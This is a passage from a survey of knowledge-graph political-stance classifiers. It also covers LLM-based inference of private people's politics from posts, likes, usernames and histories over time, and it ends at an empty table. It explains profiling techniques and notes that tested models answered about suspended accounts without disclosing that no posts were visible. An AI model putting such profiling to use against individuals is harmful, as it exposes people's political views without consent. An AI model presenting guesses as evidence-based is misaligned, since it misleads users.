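KGAP builds a small graph for each article. One node represents the document, and its starting embedding comes from the headline. Each paragraph has its own node, with an embedding from RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. A program called TagMe finds the politicians, parties and other entities that the article mentions, and each entity has a node with its TransE embedding. KGAP then links the document to every paragraph, each paragraph to the ones before and after it, and each paragraph to the entities it mentions. The triples' content enters this graph only through the TransE embeddings.

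A *graph neural network* then updates each node using its neighbours. For a node with embedding *x*, the gated version of KGAP calculates:

*u* = Θₛ*x* + Σᵣ (average of Θᵣ*x*ⱼ over all neighbours *j* linked by edge type *r*)

*a* = σ(*W*[*u*, *x*] + *b*)

new *x* = *a* ⊙ tanh(*u*) + (1 − *a*) ⊙ *x*

The first line gathers new information by adding the node's own embedding to the average embedding of its neighbours, averaging separately for each type of link. Each Θ is a table of learned weights, so entities can affect a paragraph differently than neighbouring paragraphs do. The second line computes a gate, *a*, which the function σ keeps between 0 and 1. The third line uses the gate to mix the new information with the node's existing embedding, number by number (the meaning of ⊙), while tanh keeps the new information between −1 and 1. If one number in a paragraph's embedding is 0.2, the new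 information is 0.8 and the gate is 0.25, the result is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

KGAP does this twice. In the first round, a paragraph that mentions Hawley receives information from his embedding. In the second, some of that information reaches the next paragraph, which may refer to him only as "the senator". KGAP then averages the paragraph embeddings and converts the average into a probability for each label.

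The gated version of KGAP classified 89.6% of articles correctly on SemEval, the hyperpartisan news dataset, and 86.0% on a set of AllSides articles. A simpler version without the gate scored 87.0% on AllSides. RoBERTa embeddings without a graph scored 87.1% on SemEval and 85.4% on AllSides, so KGAP added at most about 2.5 points on SemEval and 1.6 on AllSides.

Not all of that gain came from political facts. When Feng and colleagues cut the links between paragraphs and entities in the gated version, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on SemEval but only 0.5 on AllSides. Cutting the links between neighbouring paragraphs lowered accuracy on AllSides by 3.5 points, so paragraph order contributed more there than political information about the people mentioned. Replacing the political graph with Freebase, a general-purpose knowledge graph, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on SemEval and 0.2 on AllSides.

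They also removed triples gradually. With only 10% to 20% of the triples, most of the gain remained. Adding more helped little, though the gain often rose again when the graph was complete. Redundancy may explain why the additional triples helped so little, since the graph has about ten per entity and many of them support the same conclusion. A program that has the triple "strongly oppose, liberal values" for Cruz gains little from a second triple that gives his party.

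### Random walks and partisan graphs

In *KCD*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) took chains of facts from the same political graph. Their program starts at an entity in the article and follows randomly chosen relations, for example from Donald Trump to Amy Coney Barrett, whom he appointed, and from her to the Supreme Court. It writes each chain as a sentence, turns the sentence into an embedding and gives more weight to chains that fit the paragraph. An expert can make some relations more likely to be chosen, although in the experiments all were equally likely.

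KCD also adds the topic, sentiment and tense of each paragraph, and whether it contains a quotation. Its best reported scores were 90.9% on SemEval and 87.4% on AllSides, and its five-run averages were 89.9% and 87.2%. Without the walks it scored 87.3% and 85.5%, almost the same as RoBERTa alone. Walks of seven to nine triples worked best. This is a little odd, because a walk that long can easily end at a politician unrelated to the article. The method helped most when labels were scarce. Trained on a tenth of the usual articles, KCD beat every rival system by at least 5.7 points on SemEval and 9.7 on AllSides.

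KHAN is based on the idea that liberals and conservatives associate different things with the same person. Ko and colleagues collected 496,071 posts from two Reddit forums, r/Liberal and r/Conservative, and built a separate knowledge graph from each. The liberal graph has 5,581 entities and the conservative one has 6,316. They took neutral background facts from YAGO, a general-purpose knowledge graph.

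KHAN then injects all three kinds of knowledge into the embedding of each word. The table shows the algorithm line by line, with invented numbers and each embedding simplified to a single number. The settings α and β are both 0.5.

| Line | Operation | Example for the word "Hawley" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Start an empty list, then take each word in turn | |
| 3 | *e* = the word's ordinary embedding | 0.4 |
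| 4 | common = (1 − α) × *e* + α × YAGO embedding | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 |
| 5 | liberal = (1 − β) × common + β × liberal embedding | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.1 |
| 6 | conservative = (1 − β) × common + β × conservative embedding | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 |
| 7 | new embedding = Fuse(liberal, conservative) + *e* | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| 8–9 | Go on to the next word, and return the list at the end | |

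*Fuse* is a layer of the network that learns to combine the two partisan versions. In the example, it turns −0.1 and 0.7 into 0.3. Line 7 then adds back the original embedding to preserve the word's ordinary meaning.

The rest of KHAN relates words to other words in the same sentence, then sentences to each other, then sentences to the headline. KHAN scored 95.2% on SemEval and 92.6% on AllSides.

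| Accuracy | SemEval | AllSides |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 63.1% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, text only | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| KGAP, without the gate | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| KGAP, with the gate | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| KCD | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| KHAN | 95.2% | 92.6% |

The KHAN figure for AllSides isn't quite comparable with those above it. Ko and colleagues tested on 14,783 articles but copied the scores of the earlier systems from the KCD paper, which used 10,385. (They also reran the earlier systems themselves and put those results in an appendix.)

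The researchers added components one at a time to see how each affected accuracy, starting with words, then sentences, the headline and finally the knowledge graphs. The version with the graphs was the most accurate on both datasets and with embeddings of three different sizes. But they added the YAGO facts and both partisan graphs together, so this test can't show whether keeping liberal and conservative knowledge separate helped.

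In a second test, accuracy tended to be worst when α and β were close to 1. According to the text, a value of 1 means using no outside knowledge, so the paper concludes that the knowledge helps. But in the algorithm as printed, a value of 1 means using as much outside knowledge as possible, which would suggest that too much of it does harm. One of the two descriptions must be a mistake, so the test doesn't show whether the knowledge helps.

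### The test articles come from familiar outlets

The AllSides benchmark comes from Li and Goldwasser (2019), *Encoding Social Information with Graph Convolutional Networks for Political Perspective Detection*. They collected 10,385 articles from 86 sources and split them into training and test sets at random, by event and by date, but never by outlet. KGAP and KCD use the random split from Li and Goldwasser (2021), *Using Social and Linguistic Information to Adapt Pretrained Representations*. Ko and colleagues also don't describe separating outlets, and they state that AllSides labels each article according to the outlet that published it.

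The publisher shortcut that Baly and colleagues found may therefore have inflated the high AllSides scores, even though Li and Goldwasser deleted the source names. KHAN's accuracy on new outlets is probably well below 92.6%, but it is hard to guess how far below without a test.

A knowledge graph could make the drop smaller, because Hawley's party is the same whichever outlet mentions him. It could also make publishers easier to recognise. Osmonova, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Representation for Political Information Sources*, extracted graphs from eleven and a half years of articles in Breitbart News and *The New York Times*. Breitbart's graph centred on people in American politics, while the *Times* graph gave more space to institutions and foreign affairs. The list of entities in an article is therefore a clue to its publisher, and KGAP gives the classifier that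 list. Only a test on unseen outlets would show which effect is larger.

Accuracy can also fall when training and test articles come from different periods. Li and Goldwasser found that a text-only network was 74.6% accurate with the random division but 67.0% accurate with a division by date. They attributed the drop to new people and events. A knowledge graph is meant to supply facts about new people, so the division by date would have been a better test of KGAP than the random one.

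People labelled each SemEval article individually, so a program can't score well just by copying an outlet's rating. But the labels only record whether an article is hyperpartisan, so KHAN's 95.2% doesn't measure how well it tells left from right. The dataset also has only 645 articles, so the 2.9 points that KGAP lost without its entity links amount to about 18 articles.

### Whether language models still need the graph

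Outside knowledge was already adding less as text models improved. In 2021, Li and Goldwasser taught a network about politicians by hiding their names in sentences and training it to pick the right one, using entity embeddings learned from Wikipedia. On AllSides, this added 2.2 points to a network with older word embeddings, but only 0.9 points when the embeddings took context into account. An LLM has processed far more text about politicians such as Ted Cruz than either network, so it might gain even less.

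Fadda, Motta and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints*, tested this on the British immigration debate. They took 402 claims by 52 people from news articles published in the summer of 2023. An LLM judged whether each claim matched each of nine viewpoints, such as "economic cost of immigration" or "restricting immigration pathways". It always received the claim and the speaker's name. In one version it also received the surrounding text, and in another it received that text and a short description of the speaker. The researchers generated the descriptions from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that lists people's occupations, offices and parties.

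| F1 (0–100) | Zero-shot, text | Zero-shot, text + Wikidata | Fine-tuned, text | Fine-tuned, text + Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 77.8 | 80.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 73.8 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.1 | 72.0 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.4 | 67.7 | 84.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 68.0 | 78.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 53.5 |
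| Phi 3.5 mini | 59.2 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 57.9 |

Without fine-tuning, the descriptions helped six of the seven models. After fine-tuning, they helped GPT-4o mini and hurt all the others. Fadda and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with long inputs or with mixing two kinds of text. Consistent with this, three of the six did better with the description alone than with the surrounding text alone. Repeating the same description with every claim by a speaker may also encourage a fine-tuned model to memorise speakers.

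GPT-4o mini gained only 1.4 points after fine-tuning, and with a test set of about 660 items, that gain may come from a few answers. The larger zero-shot gain is more convincing. All seven models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Current models probably need even less help with a party leader, though a description could still help with a local councillor or somebody who took office after the model's training ended.

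A full description may also be more than a model needs. Cao and Drinkall (2024), in *Language Models Learn Metadata*, used 33,311 speeches from the British parliament and predicted whether each speaker voted for or against the motion under debate. Their simplest program ignores the speech. It calculates only

Pr(vote in favour | party that proposed the motion, party of the speaker)

from past votes. If Labour members voted for 10 of 100 Conservative motions, it predicts that the next Labour speaker will vote against one. This rule was 80% accurate, while GPolS, an earlier system that combined the text with a graph of the speakers, managed 76%. Some of the rule's lead came from an easy test, in which speeches on the same motion could be in both the training and the test set. When the test debates were later than the training debates, the rule scored 73% and GPolS 74%.

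Putting the party names in front of the text worked better than either. It raised the accuracy of MPNet, a small fine-tuned transformer, from 75% to 86% on the easy test and from 64% to 76% on the later debates. Zero-shot GPT-4o improved from 66% to 71% on both. So when the speaker is a politician with a known party, adding the party's name can help as much as adding an elaborate graph. This works particularly well in parliament, where parties usually tell their members how to vote. News articles are harder, because someone first has to work out which of the people in them matter and whether the writer is for or against them.

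### Predicting where a politician stands

KGAP treats a politician's position as known and uses it to infer an article's political leaning. *PAR* (Political Actor Representation, 2022) estimates the position itself. One application is predicting roll-call votes, in which a parliament records how each member voted.

The standard tool for this is the *ideal point model*, which gives each legislator a position *x* on a line and each bill two numbers of its own, *b* and *c*:

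chance of a yes vote = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* × *x* − *c*))

Suppose a conservative is at +1, a liberal is at −1, and a tax cut has *b* = 2 and *c* = 0. The conservative has an 88% chance of voting for it and the liberal a 12% chance. The model estimates these numbers by fitting them to past votes, so it can't place a senator who hasn't voted yet.

PAR adds factual statements about politicians and experts' ratings of their ideology as evidence. It builds a graph from the statements and uses a graph neural network to give each politician an embedding. It can therefore estimate a newly elected senator's position from party, state and past offices. The estimate may be wrong, but anyone can check it against the senator's first few votes.

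### Where stored facts mislead

A conservative who thinks Cruz has sold out to his donors might write the same sentence about the three senators in the opening example as a liberal would. A classifier that has learned to treat attacks on Republicans as liberal will mislabel this critic, along with many articles from The Bulwark. Better facts about the senators won't help, because the missing information is about the writer.

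A model also can't use facts about entities to tell apart two articles that mention the same person. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, both *The New York Times* and Fox News wrote about John Sullivan, an activist who had been inside the building. Li and Goldwasser point out that Fox presented him as an anti-Trump activist among the rioters, while the *Times* described how right-wing media were using his case to blame the left. A knowledge graph would supply the same facts about Sullivan for both articles.

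Politicians who break with their party cause a similar problem. The party rule tested by Cao and Drinkall predicts the same vote for every speaker from a party, so it misses every rebel when the majority votes the usual way. KGAP's scorecards do better with habitual rebels like Cuellar, but they can't show that a loyal senator has changed sides on one bill. Fadda and colleagues warn that descriptions of speakers can add noise in these cases, and these may be the speeches in the collection that most interest a political scientist or a journalist.

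Facts go out of date, and a current fact can be wrong for an old article. In the immigration study, the description of Keir Starmer calls him prime minister "since 2024", although the claims date from 2023, when he led the opposition. A model that took this literally would treat his attacks on the government as comments on his own policy. Feng and colleagues note that KGAP's graph doesn't record changes over time, such as a politician representing a different district after the boundaries move. The graph covers the Congresses that sat from 2015 to January 2023, so someone would have to extend it before using it on today's news. Feng and colleagues also found articles in which TagMe had missed some of the people mentioned, so stored facts about those people have no effect.

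The sources of the facts can be partisan too. The AFL-CIO and Heritage Action choose which votes count towards their scores. A Democrat who disagrees with the unions about trade may therefore look less liberal in KGAP than on a scorecard from an environmental group. KHAN's two Reddit graphs are partisan by design, but they make the classifier depend on what the members of two forums happened to post.

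Partisan news may be a less distorted source than expected. Osmonova and colleagues scored the emotional tone of the links between entities in their two graphs, and the average was neutral for both Breitbart and the *Times*. The outlets differed sharply in tone on only a small share of entities and links. But tone is a poor guide to stance. The links that differed most in tone also mainly involved American politicians, whom a political classifier most needs to get right.

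### When the entities are private people

Almost everyone in KGAP's graph is a public official whose party, offices and votes are on record. The 2019 study by Li and Goldwasser included ordinary Twitter users. Its graph links articles to 1,604 users who often shared news, and links those users to any of 135 political accounts they followed, such as those of Sarah Palin and Nancy Pelosi. Only the political accounts had declared leanings. The network passes political information along the links, so a user who follows mostly Republicans gets an embedding similar to theirs, and so does an article that such users share.

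This worked very well for articles. The graph alone labeled 88.7% of them correctly in the random division, compared with 74.6% for the text alone. When the only training labels were those of the political accounts, accuracy was still 63.7%. Some of this accuracy may come from the publisher shortcut again, since people tend to share articles from the same few outlets.

To label the articles, the network also had to estimate the politics of 1,604 people who had not stated them. The researchers could not check those estimates, because they had correct answers only for the articles and the political accounts. Private people also have no scorecard or voting record that would expose a mistake. A journalist who follows Palin for work, for example, would look like one of her supporters. Such an error hardly matters in a study of news articles, but anyone who stored the estimates as triples under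 people's names would have a set of political dossiers.

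## How a person's politics are inferred from what they post

A classifier that labels a news article has only that article, but someone who has used social media for a few years may have left hundreds of posts, follows and likes. Most of these reveal very little. A person who complains about the price of pickup trucks is perhaps slightly more likely to be a Republican, but many Democrats drive trucks too. A program that combines many such weak clues can still be fairly accurate. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal* (2018), a systematic review, uses the term *behavioural residue* for traces like these, which people leave online without meaning to reveal anything about themselves.

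### Follows and Likes

Some of the early methods ignored what people wrote and looked at what they did. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, estimated Twitter users' ideology from the politicians they followed. His model resembles the ideal point model for roll-call votes, with follows in place of votes, and it assumes that people prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own:

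chance of following = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* − *c* × (*x* − *y*)²))

Here *x* is the user's position on a left-right line and *y* is the politician's. *a* measures how popular the politician is, *b* measures how interested the user is in politics, and *c* sets how much distance counts. Because the model squares the distance, doubling it quadruples the penalty.

Suppose *c* is 1, *a* + *b* is 0, and a little-known left-wing politician is at −1. A moderately left-wing user at −0.5 has a 44% chance of following this politician, and a moderately right-wing user at +0.5 has a 10% chance, so the left-wing user is 4.6 times as likely to follow. If the politician is famous, so that *a* + *b* is 2, the chances rise to 85% and 44%, and the left-wing user is only about twice as likely to follow. Following a former president is much weaker evidence of a user's politics than following an obscure member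 of Congress, since many people follow presidents whose politics they dislike. The model considers all the politicians a user follows, along with those the user could have followed but didn't, and finds the position that fits best. Barberá's samples ranged from 49,142 users in Germany to 301,537 in the United States.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personal traits from Facebook Likes. They compressed a table of 55,000 Likes into 100 numbers per person and based their predictions on those numbers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their program correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time.

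According to *Parsimonious data* (2017), a single Facebook Like can predict how a person votes in a country with several parties. This is less surprising if the Like is for a politician, because liking a party leader's post is much closer to voting for that party than liking a band is.

### Asking a language model about each text

Follows and Likes are useful only to someone who can collect them in bulk and has a model fitted to such data. An LLM can infer a person's politics from ordinary posts without either. Lee and colleagues tested how well this works with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that anyone can download.

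The 3,511 Debate.org users in the study wrote 22,265 texts between 2007 and 2018, counting everything one user argued in one debate as a single text. The site's users sorted their debates into 23 categories, such as religion, cars and music, and the researchers treated every category except "Politics" as non-political. For the 1,992 Reddit users, they collected up to 100 recent comments each and removed those from r/Conservative and r/democrats, the two forums they had used to label the users. They then combined each user's comments in one forum into a single text, which produced 45,960 texts, or about 23 per user. They used GPT-4o to sort the forums into the same 23 categories.

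Each model had to decide whether the author's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o received no examples, but Llama's instructions included two because it often didn't follow the required format. One example labelled "I support lower taxes for businesses" Republican with a confidence of 5.

Random guessing would score a macro F1 of 0.5. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Llama scored 0.62 and 0.53, so it did little better than chance on Reddit. GPT-4o's confidence ratings were a useful guide to which of its answers to trust. It scored about 0.5 when its confidence was lowest and above 0.8 when it was highest.

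### Three ways to combine the answers

Lee and colleagues used three methods to combine the answers about a user's texts into one answer about the user. For example, GPT-4o might label three of a user's texts Democratic, with confidences of 2, 2 and 1, and two Republican, with confidences of 5 and 3.

| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three Democratic texts against two Republican ones | Democratic |
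| Confidence-weighted average | Republican counts as 1 and Democratic as 0: (5 + 3) ÷ (2 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3) = 0.62, which rounds to 1 | Republican |
| Maximum confidence | Only the text with a confidence of 5 counts | Republican |

If several texts share the highest confidence, the third method takes a majority vote among them. This method gave the best results in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text tested.

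| GPT-4o, macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts, all topics | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Single texts, non-political topics | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Per user, non-political topics, confidence-weighted | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Per user, non-political topics, maximum confidence | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Per user, political topics, maximum confidence | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On Reddit, people's writing outside political forums revealed their politics nearly as well as their writing inside them. The maximum-confidence method used an average of only 2.4 of each user's 21 non-political texts, so a few unguarded comments can provide most of the information needed to infer a user's politics, if a model can find them.

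Some of the material labelled non-political was arguably political. GPT-4o assigned categories based on each forum's description, and it filed r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/climateskeptics under science and r/FOXNEWS under news. To test the effect, the researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise political texts and, for half of the users, removed any it found in the other categories. GPT-4o's score on the remaining texts was 0.72 on Reddit and 0.67 on Debate.org, so part of the 0.80 probably came from people discussing politics in forums about something else. The 0.72 is still well above chance, but some political talk probably remained, because the classifier had a macro F1 of only 0.67 at recognising political texts on Reddit.

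### What 23 texts are worth

It is easy to calculate how much pooling should help if every text were an independent clue. Suppose a model reads each text correctly 62% of the time. With three texts, a majority vote is right if all three readings are correct or if exactly two are:

0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 = 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.68

The same calculation for 23 texts adds up the chances of 12, 13 and so on up to 23 correct readings:

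Σ (from *k* = 12 to 23) of C(23, *k*) × 0.62^*k* × 0.38^(23 − *k*) = 0.88

C(23, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* readings are the correct ones.

| Independent texts | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 23 | 88% |

A majority vote over a person's real texts does much worse than it would if the texts were independent. In the test with half of the Reddit users, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.63 on single texts and 0.73 with a majority vote over all of a user's remaining texts. F1 and accuracy are usually close when two parties are equally common, so voting over a user's 20 or so texts worked about as well as voting over five independent ones.

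A person's posts aren't independent evidence of their politics, because the same person wrote all of them. A Democrat in Texas might hunt, go to church and post about both. A model that treats hunting as a sign that someone is Republican will probably misclassify most of this person's posts, and giving it more of them will repeat the mistake rather than correct it.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of texts from three-quarters of users, but only 38% from the remaining quarter, who don't fit the usual pattern. The average is still 62%. But with 23 texts each, a majority vote is right for 98% of the first group and 12% of the second, or 76% overall. More texts wouldn't help, because with thousands per person the vote would be right for nearly everyone in the first group and almost nobody in the second, or about 75% overall. Pooling texts removes random errors, but it makes the model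 more consistently wrong about people whose habits are unusual for their party.

The calculation is also too pessimistic in one way, because it treats every text as equally informative. Most people's comments about a television series or a broken boiler contain no political clue, but a majority vote gives them the same weight as a rant about taxes. In the same test, using only the most confident answers raised the score from 0.73 to 0.85. This score includes texts from political forums, so it doesn't measure what someone reveals by accident.

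### Topics and words that give people away

Some subjects reveal much more about a person's politics than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.74 from what people wrote about religion, almost as high as from their political debates (0.75). It scored 0.70 for science and 0.69 for health, and did worse on sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking was similar for both models. It was somewhat less similar across Debate.org and Reddit, where GPT-4o's scores by category had a correlation of 0.67. The ranking therefore probably depends more on the subjects than on the model or the group of users.

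Lee and colleagues tested whether a category's closeness to politics could explain its score. They compared the average embedding of each category's debate titles with that of the political debates, and also measured how many people took part in both. Categories that were closer on either measure tended to have higher scores, with correlations of about 0.6. The two measures overlap, since people who enjoy arguing about politics bring political language into other debates.

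The researchers also averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained a given word. The average was low for "penny", "foods" and "space", and high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", as well as for "Tesla" in forums about cars, "boomer" in forums about entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in forums about music. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" and "EV" (electric vehicle) more than Republicans did, so simply counting these words would also help infer a person's party. But both groups used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so counting those words would reveal almost nothing about party, and GPT-4o must have used the words around them.

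A word's high score doesn't prove that the word itself revealed the author's politics, because the score also reflects everything else in the same texts. "Tesla" may score highly partly because people who mention the company often go on to mention Elon Musk. The associations between words and politics also change over time. Someone who praised a Tesla in 2015 was more likely to be an environmentalist than a Musk supporter, so a model that applied the associations of 2024 to old posts could misclassify their authors.

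### Trained classifiers and newer models

Lee and colleagues also trained ten conventional classifiers on labelled texts from the same websites, five using weighted word counts and five using embeddings. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best of them nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 0.61 to its 0.62. On political texts, GPT-4o did clearly better, scoring 0.71 to 0.62 on Debate.org and 0.78 to 0.66 on Reddit. It did so without the thousands of labelled texts that the conventional classifiers needed.

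The comparison may overstate how well the trained classifiers perform. GPT-4o's score per Reddit user for non-political text was 0.69 in this comparison, down from 0.80. That would make sense if the researchers split the data by text, so that each test portion held only about a fifth of a person's texts. In that case, the classifiers had trained on other texts by the people they were tested on, and could have learned to recognise prolific authors as BERT recognised publishers. The results on Debate.org are consistent with this. After the researchers limited each person to ten texts, the best word-count classifier's score on non-political texts fell from 0.61 to 0.58, while the score of GPT-4o, which was given no training texts to memorise, rose slightly. The smaller training set may explain some of the fall.

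GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are old by December 2026, and newer models probably classify single texts more accurately. Even small gains could matter a lot. If a model classified 70% of texts correctly instead of 62%, a majority vote over 23 independent texts would be right 98% of the time instead of 88%. But a better model still can't use clues that a person never left, and it may still mistake the churchgoing hunter for a Republican.

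*GraphProfiler* (2026) turns a person's post history into a small knowledge graph in which every fact links back to the post it came from. An LLM then uses the graph to infer traits. The method was right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark with eight personal attributes, and cited evidence for over 98% of its answers. Removing the cited posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number of random posts, so the citations mostly pointed to real clues. The attributes include age, income and occupation but not politics, which may be harder or easier to infer. However, nothing in the method is specific to those attributes, so it could also be applied to politics.

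### Giving the model a summary of the person

Pooling normally happens after the model has judged each text separately. A model can also use a person's history when judging each text, which should help with sarcasm. "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" is obviously sarcastic if the reader knows that its author has spent years attacking tax cuts. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from this example. Its labels record whether a post's author identified with the left or the right, not, as the title suggests, a stance on a particular target.

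Sucu and colleagues used posts from politics.com, an American discussion forum, that other researchers had collected by 2006. They kept 56,035 posts by 257 people who had declared a political side, and set aside 70% of each person's posts as history. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised each history in a fixed format that gave the person's apparent leaning, a level of confidence, three to five pieces of evidence, favourite topics, tone, and whom the person tended to support or criticise. Seven LLMs then classified 200 of the remaining posts, with and without the summary of the post's author.

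| Model | Post alone | Post and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 35.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Small | 34.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0% | 53.5% |

The gains look very large, but all seven models started with scores below chance. Every post came from somebody on the left or the right, so random guessing would be correct about half the time. The models probably scored lower because they could answer "unknown". The printed instructions for use with the summary allow that answer, and the researchers say they kept the instructions otherwise identical. A model that answers "unknown" for half of the posts and gets three-quarters of the rest right scores 37.5%. Declining to guess about a post that contains no clue is sensible, but the test would count it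 as an error. Much of the gain may therefore come from models answering "unknown" less often.

The summary also includes the person's apparent leaning, so a model can score well by copying that and ignoring the post. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to interpret the post, because the model would give the same answer for a post in which a Republican criticises Republicans. It matters less to anyone who only wants to know which side the author is on, since they could read that in the summary.

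A short history was nearly enough. In a second experiment, Sucu and colleagues varied both the number of posts behind each summary and the way they chose them. The best approach overall gave each post points for political words, with one point for a general term like "vote", two for a party name and three for a disputed issue like abortion. Most of the selected posts were the highest scorers, and the rest covered a range of topics. Accuracy was 66.2% with ten such posts and 70.2% with fifty. Twenty posts chosen at random did just as well, at 70.6%. Each of these figures rests on at most 50 people, so the small differences between them mean little. (The word list also includes "Trump", "Biden" and "MAGA", which can't have been much use on a forum from the early 2000s.)

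The highest score, 74%, is only somewhat better than the 68.5% that two researchers achieved on the same forum in 2008, and with 200 test posts the difference could easily be chance. The 2008 method combined word counts with a record of who quoted whom, so whom a person argues with may reveal about as much about their politics as a detailed summary of what they write.

### Starting from a username

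In both studies, the researchers gave the models the posts. People have some accidental protection from profiling because collecting posts in bulk is expensive, but a model that can browse the web might remove that protection. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only the username of an X account and asked for the owner's age, gender, social class and politics.

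The researchers first created 48 artificial accounts, each with a picture, a short biography or both, and 30 posts written by GPT-4o for an invented person. X suspended 21 of them, which left 27. None of the three models tested on these accounts refused the task. When choosing between liberal and conservative, the models were right between 48% and 52% of the time with the researchers' preferred wording, no better than guessing. The models also gave answers for the suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were visible, and those answers never mentioned that there were no posts to read. A person who receives such an answer can't tell whether it is based on posts or guessed from a name.

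The larger test used 1,384 real accounts, whose owners had described their politics in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o placed 59% of them correctly in one of three categories, and o3, a newer model designed to reason for longer, placed 42%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. But Alizadeh and colleagues had merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into a single moderate category, which probably made it by far the largest, so a program that always answered "moderate" might have matched or beaten GPT-4o.

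The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% when the researchers gave it a link to the profile instead of the username. When they kept the username but asked the question in two other ways, accuracy was 51% and 41%. The 59% was the best of six attempts on the same accounts, so it is probably a little too high even for those accounts.

This was not a reliable way to learn a stranger's politics in 2025. But the models could retrieve posts, replies and retweets, including old ones, without special access to X. They didn't use this material well, though newer models tend to fix weaknesses of this kind. Agents that can search several websites and compile a dossier would also have much more information than a single account provides.

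### Following a person over time

Anyone who can estimate a person's politics can repeat the estimate later to look for a change. *IdeoTrace* (2019) is a framework for doing this, tested on the 2016 American presidential election. It estimates the ideology of news websites and social media users together, without labels, using *matrix factorisation*. This method starts with a large table linking users to websites and looks for a few numbers per user and per website that can reproduce the table when multiplied together. Users with similar habits get similar numbers. *IdeoTrace* also pulls the estimates of socially connected users towards each other, on the assumption that they have similar views.

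The study found that the average distance between the liberal and conservative clusters grew over time. People's views may have moved apart, but the clusters could also have separated because people cut ties with acquaintances on the other side. The method's assumption about social connections pulls connected people closer together, so losing those ties could increase the distance even if nobody changed their mind.

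*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) followed 194,340 Twitter users through six quarters around the 2020 election and scored them by the media they retweeted. The share of users in the centre fell from 12.2% to 7.6%, while the share on the left rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. Retweets measure what people choose to pass on, and someone whose views haven't changed may share more partisan news as an election approaches. The study also kept only users with a score in every quarter, which leaves out people who share news only occasionally or who stopped because they were tired of politics.

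The estimates can change for reasons unrelated to a person's views. *Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks* (Shen, Bail and Volfovsky, 2026) tested this with a faster method related to Barberá's. Between 2015 and 2022, the estimated positions of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all moved about halfway towards the centre. This happened because their accounts had gained followers from across the political spectrum, not because they had become half as liberal. Such errors also affect the estimates for ordinary users, because the method places them by the politicians they follow.

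To fix this, they added language. They calculated how similar each pair of users was in the politicians they followed and in the words they used, and weighted the two measures equally. They then extracted the main dimension along which users differed from the combined table, and interpreted it as running from left to right. With this method, the average score of Republican participants in an earlier experiment fell from 1.36 in 2017 to 1.12 in 2022, while the Democrats' average stayed at −0.92. Some of these Republicans may have become more moderate. They may also have started to post more about their families and less about the news, which would make their vocabulary less partisan too.

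The method could follow only 704 of the 1,176 participants. By 2022, 335 had deleted their accounts or restricted access to them, and another 137 followed too few political accounts for a reliable estimate. The 704 had been more active on Twitter from the start, so even a careful study of how people's politics change online mostly describes the more active users.

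## How often the inference is wrong, and about whom

Most accuracy figures for political inference come from tests on people who announce their politics, because researchers need to know the right answers to score the inferences. These people are also the easiest to classify, so 90% accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the general public.

*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) compared how well a standard classifier of the time worked on three groups of American users: governors and members of Congress, people whose profiles declared a party or ideology, and ordinary users whose profiles didn't mention politics but who sometimes tweeted about it. The researchers collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person, then trained and tested the classifier separately within each group.

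| Group | Users | Share in the larger party | Accuracy | Overlap between the parties' topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
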